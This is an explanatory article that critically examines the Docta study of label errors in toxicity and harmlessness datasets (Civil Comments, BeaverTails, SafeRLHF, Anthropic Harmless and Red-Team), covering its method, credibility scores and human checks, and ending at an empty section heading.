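# Yang Liu and colleagues on label errors in the data used to train harmless language models

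## What did the study set out to check, and how were its datasets built?

Developers who want a chatbot to avoid harmful replies train it partly on texts that people have labelled, for example as toxic or safe, or as a worse answer than another. Labellers make mistakes, which end up in the training data. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2024), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They ran an automatic tool called Docta over eleven datasets of online comments and chatbot conversations, and reported that on average 6.16% of the labels were wrong. They then replaced the suspect labels and trained models on the revised data.

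Those models were classifiers, which assign a text to a class such as safe or unsafe and don't write text themselves. Developers can use the datasets to make a chatbot harmless, but the researchers didn't train a chatbot on the changed labels and look at what it wrote.

The 6.16% figure covers flagged labels, the ones Docta marks as probably wrong, and people checked only samples of them. A text's raw label is the one it has before Docta changes anything, and its cleaned label is the one it has afterwards, whether or not the change was an improvement. Strictly, a label error is a raw label that differs from the right one, but people can reasonably dispute whether a single right label exists for toxicity or harm.

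Yang Liu, the senior author, is a computer scientist at UC Santa Cruz, and his university profile gives learning from "dynamic and noisy data" as the central question of his work. Jialu Wang was at the same university. Zhaowei Zhu and Hao Cheng were at Docta.ai, the company behind the tool, so the tool's makers also tested it. On its project page, *Docta* (2023), the company offers the code free for non-commercial use and asks commercial users to get in touch. These ties are not unusual in machine learning and don't count against the numbers, but they are a reason to look closely at how the authors set up the test.

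### Why bother with human labels?

A few months before the study came out, Liu (2023) argued in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* that it was debatable at best to say human labelling had become obsolete. The idea had some appeal because large language models (LLMs) learn mostly from unlabelled internet text and can label data themselves for much less money than people charge.

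Liu argued in part that models mislabel things too. He cited a report by Toloka, a data-labelling company, in which GPT-4 sorted positive from negative reviews with 93% accuracy, while trained annotators managed 95.3%. That comparison used a model from 2023 and is probably more out of date than the rest of his argument. His point about auditing is more durable. People who collect human labels have had years to develop checks on them, such as payment schemes that reward care, spot checks, and software that looks for errors. Liu worried that the low price of machine labels would tempt people to trust them without similar checks. He also pointed out that training a model to be harmless depends on human judgments, and that published collections of those judgments contain mistakes.

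The 2023 study also argues that the obvious way to reduce label errors, asking more people about each text, is too expensive. Jigsaw, the Google unit that published the largest of the datasets, paid 1.5 cents for each judgment. At that price, collecting ten judgments in each of seven categories for about two million comments would cost $2.1 million. Zhu and colleagues estimate roughly two million dollars and conclude that the field needs an automatic method. A leading AI company could easily afford that amount, but a university lab could not.

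### How a safety label gets into a model

The most direct route is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing language model further on chosen examples. Training the model to imitate conversations marked safe also means training it to imitate any unsafe replies that were marked safe by mistake.

Label errors can also affect a chatbot less directly, through a reward model (also called a preference model), which scores replies. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic built one. Crowdworkers saw two replies to the same conversation and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these preference pairs to train a model to give harmful replies lower scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they used the scores to train the chatbot to write higher-scoring replies. In rejection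 sampling, they had the chatbot write sixteen replies and kept the two with the best scores, without changing the chatbot itself. If crowdworkers often marked the worse reply as the better one, the scores would favor more harmful replies under both methods.

Developers can also use labels to train a filter, a classifier that removes toxic text from a language model's training data or screens a chatbot's replies before a user sees them. If toxic texts are wrongly marked safe, the filter learns to let similar texts through, and if innocent texts are marked unsafe, it will block innocent texts.

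The damage from a given number of wrong labels has to be measured. A few random errors among 300,000 labels probably do very little, but consistent errors on one kind of request could do more.

### Five sources, eleven datasets

The authors drew on five public collections. Docta needs each text to belong to one of a fixed set of classes, and the authors used two classes, harmless and harmful. Most of the collections did not come in that form.

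| Source | What it holds | What it records about each item | Yes/no datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Civil Comments | about 2 million online comments | share of raters who voted "yes" in each of seven categories | 7 |
| PKU BeaverTails | over 300,000 single exchanges with a chatbot | safe or unsafe | 1 |
| PKU SafeRLHF | over 300,000 prompts, each with two replies | a safety label for each reply | 1 |
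| Anthropic Harmless | over 42,000 pairs of conversations | which of the two is less harmful | 1 |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 38,961 conversations | a rating from 0 to 4 | 1 |

The two PKU collections, from Peking University, needed the least work. BeaverTails already had a yes/no label. For SafeRLHF, the authors joined the prompt to each reply separately and kept that reply's label. They do not say who assigned the labels in either collection, though the paper that introduced BeaverTails calls it a "human-preference dataset" in its title.

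### Civil Comments: where to cut a vote

Civil Comments was a commenting platform that closed in 2017, according to Perspective API, Jigsaw's comment-scoring service. Jigsaw had people rate the comments for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexually explicit content. Three to ten people usually rated each comment, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. A comment's score in each category is the share of raters who said it belonged there, so a comment that seven of ten raters call toxic scores 0.7 for toxicity.

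Turning a share of raters' votes into a yes/no label requires a cutoff. Zhu and colleagues chose 0.3 for toxicity and one other category (identity attack, if the cutoffs follow the order of their category list) and 0.1 for the remaining five. These cutoffs are low. With ten raters, one vote reaches 0.1 and three votes reach 0.3. With three raters, one vote exceeds both cutoffs.

A more common cutoff is 0.5. Hugging Face's *Toxic Conversation*, another version of the same data, uses it as the original task page recommends, and about 8% of its comments are labeled toxic. In the study, which uses 0.3, about 14% are. A developer may want a low cutoff to catch anything that even a minority of readers finds harmful, but it changes what counts as a "wrong" label. Suppose three of ten raters call a comment toxic, so its raw label is toxic. If Docta changes the label to non-toxic, the cleaned label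 agrees with the majority, and it is hard to say that any of the ten raters made a mistake.

One of the study's main examples could be a case of this. A commenter called somebody's remark about stopping a hurricane a "silly and flawed analogy". The raw label was toxic, Docta changed it to non-toxic, and most readers would probably agree with that change. But the paper doesn't give the votes behind the raw label, so readers can't tell whether most raters misjudged the comment or only three disliked it.

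This differs from what Liu recommended in his earlier paper on human labels. He wrote that if four of six reviewers call a text toxic, a developer should treat it as 67% likely to be toxic and train with that number. Using a threshold to turn the votes into a single label discards the information about how many reviewers agreed.

### Anthropic Harmless: from "better" to "harmless"

The crowdworkers who labelled this collection tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. Anthropic's researchers mostly let them decide what "harmless" meant, according to HackerNoon's *Helpful and Harmless AI Alignment Training Improves Performance*. Each item in Anthropic's release is a pair of texts, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The format does not record whether either text is harmful in absolute terms.

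Zhu and colleagues separated each pair of conversations, labelling the less harmful one harmless and the other harmful. Since the two conversations usually differ only in the last reply, they also added the last replies as separate items with the same labels. Half the items are therefore labelled harmful, whatever they contain.

In one pair, the user asks, "Who can I steal money from?" The assistant advises against stealing and recommends earning money in one reply, and in the other it says, "You're not allowed to take money from anyone without their permission." Both replies refuse the request. The crowdworker had to pick one as worse and reasonably picked the reply about permission, so the splitting rule makes that reply an example of harmful text.

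The rule can also label a harmful conversation harmless, as it does with one of the conversations in another pair. In both, the assistant explains how to record a woman without her knowledge, and only what it says afterwards differs.

The crowdworkers made neither of these errors. They judged which of two conversations was worse, and the authors' rule turned that comparison into a claim about each conversation by itself. Zhu and colleagues attribute this dataset's poor initial quality primarily to the split, because both conversations in a pair can be harmful. Anthropic trained its preference model on the comparisons, so an error that exists only after the split could not have affected that model.

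### Anthropic Red-Team: a rating of what?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, told them to make a chatbot behave badly, and had them rate each conversation at the end. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

For this rating, Ganguli and colleagues asked each attacker how successful they had been at making the assistant say something bad, from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). Anthropic's data description defines the field the same way. The study by Liu and colleagues misreads the rating as a score for how harmful the conversation was, as does the project page for *Docta*, which has it running from "not harmful" to "severely harmful". Ganguli and colleagues did try asking for a separate harmfulness rating, but they saw no clear signal in the answers and left them out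 of their results.

Success and harm often go together, but they can differ because an attacker judges success partly by what they were trying to get, and other people may judge it differently. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, agreement among them and the attacker was low, at 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no. The raw ratings are therefore noisy even as ratings of success.

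The misreading affects the best-known example of an error in this data, which appears both on the Docta page and in Liu's paper. A user asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, and the assistant tries to explain. The attacker rated the conversation 1, and Docta suggests 4. Liu interprets the 1 as "rarely harmful", which would make the rating clearly wrong. On the real scale, a 1 means the attacker thought the attack had mostly failed, which isn't absurd because the reply is muddled. A reader asked whether the assistant said something bad would probably still answer yes, so the example still suggests an error, but less strongly.

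To get yes/no labels, Liu and colleagues counted ratings of 0 and 1 as harmless and ratings of 2 or higher as harmful. When Ganguli and colleagues needed yes/no labels, they counted only ratings of 3 and 4 as successful attacks. A conversation that its attacker rated 2 therefore counts as harmful in the study but as a failed attack in Anthropic's own analysis.

Liu and colleagues then added each single exchange from the conversations as a new item, alongside the whole conversations, and gave it the label of the conversation it came from. Attackers often open politely and work up to the bad request, so an innocuous exchange can end up labelled harmful. In one item, a user writes, "I just need help coming up with a plan", and the assistant asks what kind of help they need. The raw label is harmful. The exchange seems to come from a longer conversation. If it does, the attacker was rating that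 whole conversation, including whatever the plan turned out to be, rather than these two lines. Docta changed the label to harmless, which is surely right for the two lines taken alone.

Many of the labels that Docta tested came from a conversion rule rather than from an annotator. These include the labels on the split pairs in Harmless and the single exchanges in Red-Team. The Civil Comments labels are a milder case, because the votes are real but the authors chose the cutoff. A flag on such a label may point to a careless annotator or to a side effect of the rule. Anyone training a classifier on the converted data should fix both kinds of error, but the flags don't measure how well Anthropic's crowdworkers did their job, because they don't separate the annotators' mistakes from the rule's side effects. The two Anthropic datasets also have the highest rates of flagged labels of the eleven,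 as one would expect if the conversion created many of the errors.

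## How can wrong labels be found without knowing the right ones?

Docta has no correct labels to work from, so it compares each text's raw label with the raw labels of similar texts. If nine nearly identical comments are labelled "safe" and a tenth is labelled "unsafe", the tenth label is probably a mistake. Some of the neighbours' labels are wrong too, so Docta first estimates how often labellers err across the whole dataset and uses that estimate to set how much disagreement to tolerate.

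The steps come from two earlier papers, both of which tested their methods on photographs. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) showed how to estimate the error rates, and *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) added a procedure for picking out suspect labels. In the Docta paper, Zhu and colleagues combined the two methods and applied them to text. They acknowledge that they weren't aiming for a new method.

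### Finding the neighbours

Docta first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content lie close together. Liu and colleagues used the same ready-made sentence encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, for all eleven datasets. Docta then finds each text's two nearest neighbours, the two other texts whose embeddings point in the most similar directions.

The method assumes that a text and its nearest neighbours belong to the same true class, but it doesn't require anyone to know which class that is. This assumption, called clusterability, is harder to satisfy with more neighbours, so the method uses only two to estimate the error rates. It also assumes that labellers' mistakes on a text and its two neighbours are independent of one another.

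### Why pairs of labels are not enough

The error rates go into a transition matrix, T, a table of the probabilities that a text of one true class receives each possible label. Suppose that 80% of the texts in a dataset are truly safe, and that T looks like this:

| True class | Chance of the label "safe" | Chance of the label "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unsafe | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Docta has to recover these numbers from the labels alone. Each of the two rows adds up to 1, so each has only one unknown. The true share of safe texts, p, is the third unknown.

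Counting single labels gives only one equation for three unknowns. The share of "safe" labels is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, but many other combinations of values would give the same result.

The next step is to pair each text with its nearest neighbour. Both texts have the same true class, so the chance that both are labelled "safe" is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.656. The labels differ in 0.208 of pairs, and both are "unsafe" in 0.136. These three shares add only one new fact, because they must sum to 1 and the first plus half of the second must equal the 76% already known.

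A second dataset with quite different error rates would give the same counts so far:

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that are truly safe | 80% | 70% |
| Safe texts with the label "safe" | 90% | 94.3% |
| Unsafe texts with the label "safe" | 20% | 33.2% |
| Single labels: "safe" | 76% | 76% |
| Pairs: both "safe" | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Pairs: one of each | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Pairs: both "unsafe" | 13.6% | 13.6% |
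| Threes: all "safe" | 58.5% | 59.9% |

Among 1,000 texts, the first dataset has 40 unsafe texts labelled safe, and the second has about 100. Only the count of groups of three, each made up of a text and its two neighbours, distinguishes the two datasets. This count provides the missing third equation.

Zhu, Song and Liu proved that singles, pairs and threes are also enough with more than two classes, given exact frequencies and two conditions on T. First, T must be invertible, which for two classes means that its rows differ. Second, each class must receive its own label more often than any other label. Without the second condition, a solution with the classes swapped would always fit the counts equally well. For example, a dataset with 20% safe texts, whose labellers usually choose the wrong label, would produce exactly the same counts as the first dataset in the table.

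Real frequencies never match the predicted ones exactly, so Docta searches for the T and p whose predicted counts come closest to the observed ones. This takes a lot of data. The two datasets in the table differ by only 1.4 percentage points in their share of all-safe threes. Chance could easily hide a gap that small in a sample of 1,000 texts, but probably not in a collection of 300,000.

### Choosing which labels to flag

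T describes the whole dataset and doesn't identify individual wrong labels. To find those, Docta scores each label by how well it agrees with the labels of neighbouring examples. Zhu, Dong and Liu used ten neighbours for this step; the Docta paper doesn't fix a number.

The score is the cosine similarity between two lists. The first gives the share of neighbours with each label, and the second has a 1 for the text's own label and a 0 for each of the others. If seven of ten neighbours are labelled "safe" and the rest "unsafe", the text scores 0.92 if its own label is "safe" and 0.39 if it is "unsafe". With two classes, this ranks texts in the same order as counting the neighbours that agree, so the formula makes a difference only with three or more.

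Docta then ranks the texts with the label "safe" from lowest score to highest, and does the same for those with the label "unsafe". To decide how far up each ranking to flag, it uses Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of a label given the true class into the chance of the true class given the label:

- In the first dataset, 760 of 1,000 texts carry the label "safe". The chance that such a text really is safe is 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.76, or about 94.7%. Docta therefore flags the lowest-scoring 5.3%, which is 40 texts.
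- The other 240 carry the label "unsafe". The chance that such a text really is unsafe is 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.24, or two thirds. Docta flags the lowest-scoring third, which is 80 texts.

Docta flags 120 labels, as many as there are label errors in the example, but some of the flagged labels may be correct. If the ranking puts a correct label too low, Docta flags it and misses a wrong one. With two classes, cleaning a flagged label means switching it to the other class, so any correct label that Docta flags becomes wrong.

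The ranking does quite well on photographs, where researchers know the right answers. Zhu, Dong and Liu tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, using labels from paid online workers, about 16% of which were wrong. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of a method's flags that are right with the share of errors it finds. Their ranking scored 83%, while four rival methods that train a model on the noisy labels scored between 55% and 65%. But when every method used the same high-quality embeddings, the ranking scored 87% and the best rival scored 83%, so much of the original advantage seems to have come from the embeddings.

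### Data credibility

Zhu and colleagues condense T into a single score, data credibility. If every label were right, T would be the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Credibility measures how close T comes to that:

credibility = 1 − E‖T − I‖ / √(2K)

K is the number of classes. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. E is an average over texts, which has no effect when all texts share the same T. Dividing by √(2K) keeps the score between 0 and 1.

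For two classes, the credibility formula reduces to 1 minus the root mean square of the two error rates. In BeaverTails, the collection of single chatbot exchanges, the estimated error rates are 15.4% and 11.1%. Their root mean square is 0.134, so credibility is 0.866, as the paper reports. The worked example above has a credibility of 0.842.

The score does not depend on how common each class is, so a dataset with very few wrong labels can still get a poor score if unsafe texts are rare and labellers often miss them.

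Anthropic Harmless scores 0.50, the lowest of the eleven. Both rows of its matrix are 0.502 and 0.498, so a text's label is close to a coin toss whatever its true class, and carries no information about harm. Labels can score 0.50 and still be informative, for example if they are right for every safe text and wrong for 71% of unsafe ones. A score of 0 would mean that every label was wrong, and swapping the two classes would repair the dataset.

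The two identical rows in the matrix Docta found do not show that Anthropic's crowdworkers were guessing. Liu and colleagues split each pair into two nearly identical conversations with opposite labels, so the nearest neighbour of a conversation is probably the other half of its pair. If so, neighbours would disagree more often than chance, however careful the crowdworkers had been. Under the method's assumptions, neighbours agree at least as often as chance, so its equations cannot represent this disagreement. The closest fit is a matrix with two identical rows.

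### Where the method can break

A milder form of the same problem arises with sentence encoders, which place texts with similar content close together. Two replies to the same criminal request have similar content even if one refuses and the other helps, so neighbouring texts can differ in how harmful they are.

Docta's correction looks right in one of the paper's examples and doubtful in another. In the first, a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books, and the assistant answers that this cannot be done legally. Docta changed the label from unsafe to safe, so the embeddings must capture something about refusals. In the second, a user wants to get into the boss's safe at work. The assistant recommends asking the boss for the combination and adds that professional safecrackers exist but are expensive. This reply is fairly harmless, but Docta changed its label from safe to unsafe, probably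 because many of its neighbours were about breaking into things.

Zhu and colleagues don't report how often clusterability holds for text about harm. Zhu, Song and Liu measured it for photographs in CIFAR-10, using embeddings from a network trained on partly wrong labels. An image and its two nearest neighbours shared a class about 88% of the time when 20% of the training labels were wrong, and about 79% when 40% were. The researchers still recovered T fairly accurately from real human labels, so the method can work even when clusterability sometimes fails.

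Poor embeddings do more damage. In tests by Zhu, Dong and Liu, the F1 score for finding errors in the human-labelled pictures fell from 87% to 60% when they switched to a network trained on a different set of photographs. An outside paper, *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), also describes the method as sensitive to the choice of embedding and distance measure. *Beyond Images* (Zhu, Wang and Liu, 2022) had already addressed estimating T from lower-quality embeddings, but the Docta paper uses the original 2021 equations.

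Mistakes that labellers share are probably a more serious problem. If labellers consistently misjudge one kind of request, a wrong label's neighbours will be wrong in the same way, so Docta would miss these errors and might flag the few correct labels among them. It is best at finding scattered, random errors, which tend to do the least harm to a model trained on a large dataset.

#### One matrix for every text

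Docta's equations also assume that T is the same for every text, which would mean a labeller is as likely to misjudge a subtle insult as a blatant one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating T separately for each group of similar texts, but they publish only one matrix per dataset.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call it "ungrounded" to assume that annotation errors don't depend on the content. They give each preference pair its own probability that the recorded choice is reversed. They predict this probability from the lengths of the replies, how improbable the replies are under a language model, and how clearly the model being trained favours one over the other. A pair with a flip probability of one half has no effect on training. Above one half, training can push the model towards the reply that the annotator rejected.

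Unlike Docta, their approach requires training the error model and the language model together, and it depends on having picked the right predictors. But the premise is hard to dispute, and older image experiments support it. On CIFAR-10 pictures with 60% wrong labels, where the errors depended on the image, Zhu, Song and Liu trained a classifier to 77% accuracy using 300 local matrices and to 71% using a single one. With a hundred classes, the local matrices did slightly worse than a single one because each had thousands of entries to estimate from limited data. A two-class text dataset has only three unknowns per group, so local estimates seem feasible for the larger collections here.

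#### Scores after cleaning

After Docta changed the flagged labels, credibility rose in all eleven datasets. Some of the changes:

| Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 0.736 | 0.800 |
| Civil Comments, severe toxicity | 0.686 | 0.850 |
| BeaverTails | 0.866 | 0.924 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.884 | 0.928 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 0.500 | 0.767 |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 0.819 | 0.875 |

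The rise in credibility after cleaning is weak evidence that the labels improved. The new scores come from the same estimator, which measures agreement among neighbours, and Docta had just changed the labels that agreed least. Credibility would tend to rise even if many of those labels had been right. Checks by people are a better test, and Liu and colleagues ran some.

Zhu and colleagues also interpret the remaining gap to 1 as a sign that Docta is conservative and leaves doubtful labels alone. They may be right, but the estimator cannot distinguish label errors from neighbours that truly belong to different classes, and correct cleaning would not close that part of the gap. They also put the gain in Civil Comments at "nearly 30%", although the largest gain in their results, for severe toxicity, is 16.4 points, or 24%.

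#### Numbers that don't fit together

The matrix for Civil Comments toxicity cannot describe the raw labels. Its rows are (0.703, 0.297) and (0.227, 0.773). If the first class is non-toxic, at most 70.3% of labels could be non-toxic, and only if every comment were truly non-toxic. If the order is reversed, the maximum is 77.3%. Yet Liu and colleagues report that 86% of the raw labels are non-toxic.

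Liu and colleagues may have estimated T on a sample with more even classes, or the search may have settled on a poor fit. The paper gives no explanation and doesn't mention balancing the classes. The other six categories could have the same problem, because the paper puts the ratio of harmless to harmful comments in Civil Comments at about ten to one, or about 91% harmless, while under all seven matrices at most 87.3% of labels can be harmless.

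A second mismatch is that Docta flagged a smaller share of labels in all eleven datasets than the lower of the two estimated error rates. In BeaverTails, the matrix implies that between 11.1% and 15.4% of labels are wrong, whatever the mix of classes. Bayes' rule should then flag the same share, but Docta flagged 6.96%. Zhu, Dong and Liu ran their detector 21 times on randomly altered copies of the data and kept only the labels that it flagged in more than half of the runs. A similar filter might account for some of the difference, but the Docta paper doesn't describe one.

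So either the matrices overstate the errors or the authors flagged fewer labels than their rule requires. It is safer to treat the credibility scores as a rough ranking of the datasets than as measurements. The share of flagged labels depends on these scores less directly than the paper suggests, and people can check a flagged label by reading the text.

### What the software takes in and returns

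The open-source version of *Docta* is a Python package that accepts text, images, tables or precomputed embeddings and doesn't train a model. The user lists the data and settings in a configuration file, and the package loads the data, computes and saves the embeddings, runs the detector and writes a report. The developers strongly recommend a graphics processor for computing the embeddings, but an ordinary processor is enough for the detection.

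Docta comes with demonstrations on Anthropic's conversations, photographs with human labels, and tabular data. Another demonstration searches images for rare patterns rather than label errors. In the Red-Team demonstration, Docta keeps the original scale from 0 to 4 instead of reducing it to yes or no. It returns each conversation with the attacker's rating intact and adds its own proposed rating in a field called "suggest_rating". Users can compare the two before changing anything, which is advisable because the developers warn that users rely on the sample results at their own risk.

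## How many wrong labels did it find, and were they really wrong?

Docta flagged at least 2% of the labels in every dataset and about 15% in the worst one. In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues say they "find and fix" these errors, but in a table caption they describe the flags as "not fully verified by human annotators". People checked samples from only three of the eleven datasets:

| Dataset | Flagged labels | Items people checked |
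|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, obscenity | 2.22% | 0 |
| Civil Comments, sexually explicit | 2.35% | 0 |
| Civil Comments, threats | 3.95% | 0 |
| Civil Comments, insults | 4.39% | 0 |
| SafeRLHF | 4.46% | 200 |
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 4.82% | 2,200 |
| Civil Comments, severe toxicity | 5.40% | 0 |
| Civil Comments, identity attacks | 5.74% | 0 |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% | 200 |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.36% | 0 |
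| Anthropic Harmless | 15.11% | 0 |

The 6.16% figure is the unweighted average of these eleven percentages, so each Anthropic dataset counts as much as a set of labels for two million comments. Without the two Anthropic datasets, where many labels came from the authors' conversion rules, the average is 4.48%.

Some flags look right. Besides the hurricane comment and the refusal to help hack Amazon, the published examples include a reply that suggests narrowing the gap between rich and poor through a higher minimum wage and higher taxes on the wealthy. Docta changed that reply's label from unsafe to safe, and it changed the label on a comment calling another user "shallow and egotistical" from non-toxic to toxic. Another change is harder to defend. A user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the assistant describes several supposed mechanisms before adding that no scientific evidence supports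 a causal link. Docta changed the label from unsafe to safe, though a careful reader could easily call the reply medical misinformation. The authors chose which examples to print, so we can't tell from them how often a flag is right.

### One collection, many error rates

The 15.11% for Anthropic Harmless comes from the split pairs. Liu and colleagues also ran Docta on whole pairs, joining the two conversations into one text with a label for whether the second was more harmful. Docta flagged 5.4% of these pairs.

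That is closer to the question the crowdworkers answered, but still a shaky estimate of their mistakes. The flagged pairs include the two refusals to help with stealing, where either choice is reasonable, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ranking two safe or two harmful conversations can be subjective. The nearest-neighbour assumption is also harder to believe for pairs, because two pairs about the same crime have similar content, but the worse conversation may come first in one and second in the other.

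The project page for *Docta* gives another set of numbers. It lists 11,959 errors among 42,537 Harmless pairs, or 28%, and counts 484 of those errors as "reversed pairs", a term it doesn't define. Docta probably flagged at least one of the two labels in 28% of pairs but swapped both in only 484, or 1.1% of all pairs. For Red-Team, the page lists 3,165 errors among 38,961 whole conversations, or 8%. The paper's 12.36% also covers the single exchanges taken from those conversations.

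Other researchers get much higher figures for Anthropic's full preference collection, which covers helpfulness as well as harmlessness. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 38.97% using another automatic method. For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), Yeh, Wang and colleagues had three members of their lab relabel 160 pairs, half from each part of the collection. In 25% of pairs, the majority preferred the reply that the crowdworker had rejected, and in another 25% the majority called both replies bad.

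The estimates for roughly the same data range from about 1% to 39%. Most of that spread must come from differences in method and in what each group counts as an error, so none of the estimates means much without a description of how it was made.

### A check on 2,000 comments

The best test of the flags is in the paper's appendix. Zhu and colleagues drew 1,000 flagged comments at random from the Civil Comments toxicity data and another 1,000 that Docta had not flagged, and asked in-house annotators to judge them all. For the flagged comments, the results were:

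| Docta's change | Comments | Annotators agreed | Annotators sided with the raw label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic to toxic | 903 | 342 (38%) | 561 (62%) |
| Toxic to non-toxic | 97 | 73 (75%) | 24 (25%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 415 (41.5%) | 585 (58.5%) |

The annotators found 189 wrong labels (18.9%) among the 1,000 unflagged comments. A flagged label was more than twice as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, and with samples this large, chance can't explain the difference. But the annotators thought most of the flagged labels were right.

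That result isn't unusual for an automatic method. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, which used a different detector on other datasets, crowdworkers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels. Those researchers treated the flags as candidates for people to check, while Zhu and colleagues changed every flagged label and trained models on the result.

The two kinds of change did very differently, probably in part because the cutoff for toxicity is only 0.3. With that cutoff, a comment has a raw label of "non-toxic" only if roughly 70% or more of the original raters saw nothing toxic in it. Nine in ten of Docta's changes overruled such a majority by relabeling the comment "toxic", and the in-house annotators usually sided with the original raters. A change from "toxic" to "non-toxic" may overrule only three raters out of ten.

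### From 69% to 10%

Zhu and colleagues summarise this check with a "hit rate" of 68.71%. The annotators found 604 wrong labels in the 2,000 comments, and Docta had flagged 415 of them. Half of the sample consisted of flagged comments, while Docta flagged only 4.82% of the full dataset, so the hit rate doesn't mean that Docta finds about two thirds of the errors in the dataset.

The authors don't correct for this, so the following calculation is not theirs, though it uses only their counts. In 10,000 typical comments:

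- Docta flags 482, and 41.5% of those labels are wrong, which makes 200 errors found.
- It leaves 9,518 alone, and 18.9% of those labels are wrong, which makes 1,799 errors missed.
- The share of errors found is 200 / 1,999, or about 10%.

Sampling error could move that figure to roughly 8% or 12%. Flagging 4.82% of comments at random would find 4.82% of the errors, so Docta does about twice as well as chance.

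The same arithmetic implies that about 20% of the toxicity labels are wrong, four times the share that Docta flagged. It seems unlikely that a fifth of the labels are plain mistakes. The low cutoff could account for many of the errors, if the annotators rejected "toxic" labels based on only a few votes. But it can't account for all of them, because only about 142 of every 1,000 unflagged comments are labeled "toxic". Even if the annotators had rejected every one of those labels, about 47 of the 189 errors would have to be comments that they found toxic and most of the original raters did not. The in-house annotators may have had a different idea of toxicity. The paper doesn't give the number of annotators who judged each comment or how often they agreed.

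### A second check points the other way

For another test, Zhu and colleagues drew 200 items at random from each of three datasets. They collected labels from two versions of ChatGPT and then from a human annotator, who had to take both the text and ChatGPT's explanations into account. They treated the human's final answers as the true labels:

| Dataset | Accuracy of raw labels | Accuracy of cleaned labels |
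|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 91.01% | 95.26% |
| BeaverTails | 89.33% | 95.88% |
| SafeRLHF | 91.51% | 96.63% |

On this evidence, cleaning removed about half of the errors or more. But the first check implies that cleaning made the toxicity labels less accurate: if annotators reject 58.5% of the changes and accept 41.5%, changing 4.82% of the labels lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

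One reason to doubt the second check is its small sample. Docta changed 4.82% of toxicity labels, so a random sample of 200 comments should contain about ten changed labels. The BeaverTails sample should contain about fourteen and the SafeRLHF sample about nine. The whole gain in accuracy depends on how one person judged those few items. In SafeRLHF, accuracy rose by 5.12 points even though Docta changed only 4.46% of the labels in the full dataset, so the sample must have contained more than its share of changed labels. Accuracy on 200 items should also be a multiple of 0.5%, but none of the six figures is. The authors may have dropped some items, but they don't mention it.

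The annotators in the two checks probably applied different standards, since small samples alone are unlikely to explain the conflict. To raise toxicity accuracy by 4.25 points, the annotator must have accepted about nine changes out of ten. If the real rate of agreement were 41.5%, a result that high would occur in about one sample in 400. The second annotator also found only 9% of the raw toxicity labels wrong, while the first check implies 20%.

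ChatGPT's explanations are an obvious possible cause of the difference. A person who reads a fluent argument for a label before deciding will tend to agree with it, and the argument may reflect the same broad patterns in language that Docta's embeddings capture. A different model's explanations might also have led to different "true labels". In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to between 10% and 20% of BeaverTails samples.

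For toxicity, the first check deserves much more weight because it covers 1,000 changed labels, while the second covers about ten. Only the second check covers BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. The label changes in those two datasets could be more accurate than those in Civil Comments, since a reply to a dangerous request may be easier to judge than a rude comment, but about two dozen changed labels are too few to show this.

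### The 90% saving in labour

Zhu and colleagues also estimate that Docta saves about 90% of the human work of finding toxic comments that carry the label "non-toxic". They assume here that people check each flag, which is a more cautious use of the tool than changing labels automatically. The estimate has three steps:

1. Docta proposes changing 4.352% of all comments from non-toxic to toxic (4.82% × 903/1,000). Annotators confirm 37.87% of those, so reading them turns up missed toxic comments equal to 1.648% of the dataset.
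2. Suppose that 3% of all comments are toxic ones with a non-toxic label. Then 1.648% is 55% of what there is to find. Someone reading at random would have to go through 55% of the comments labelled non-toxic to find as many. Those make up 86% of the dataset, so that means reading 47.24% of it.
3. The saving is 1 − 4.352/47.24, or 90.79%.

The 3% is an unmeasured assumption, which Liu and colleagues introduce with the word "suppose". The saving depends directly on this figure, because reading comments at random turns up more missed toxic ones when they are more common.

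Their annotators' results suggest that 3% is too low. Of the 189 errors among unflagged comments, at least about 47 must be missed toxic comments, and all 189 could be. Together with the ones Docta found, missed toxic comments would make up between about 6% and 20% of the dataset. At 6% the saving is roughly 80%, and at 20% it is roughly 40%. Docta would also find between 8% and 27% of the missed toxic comments instead of 55%. Even a 40% saving would be useful to a team that has to read thousands of comments.

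### Error or disagreement?

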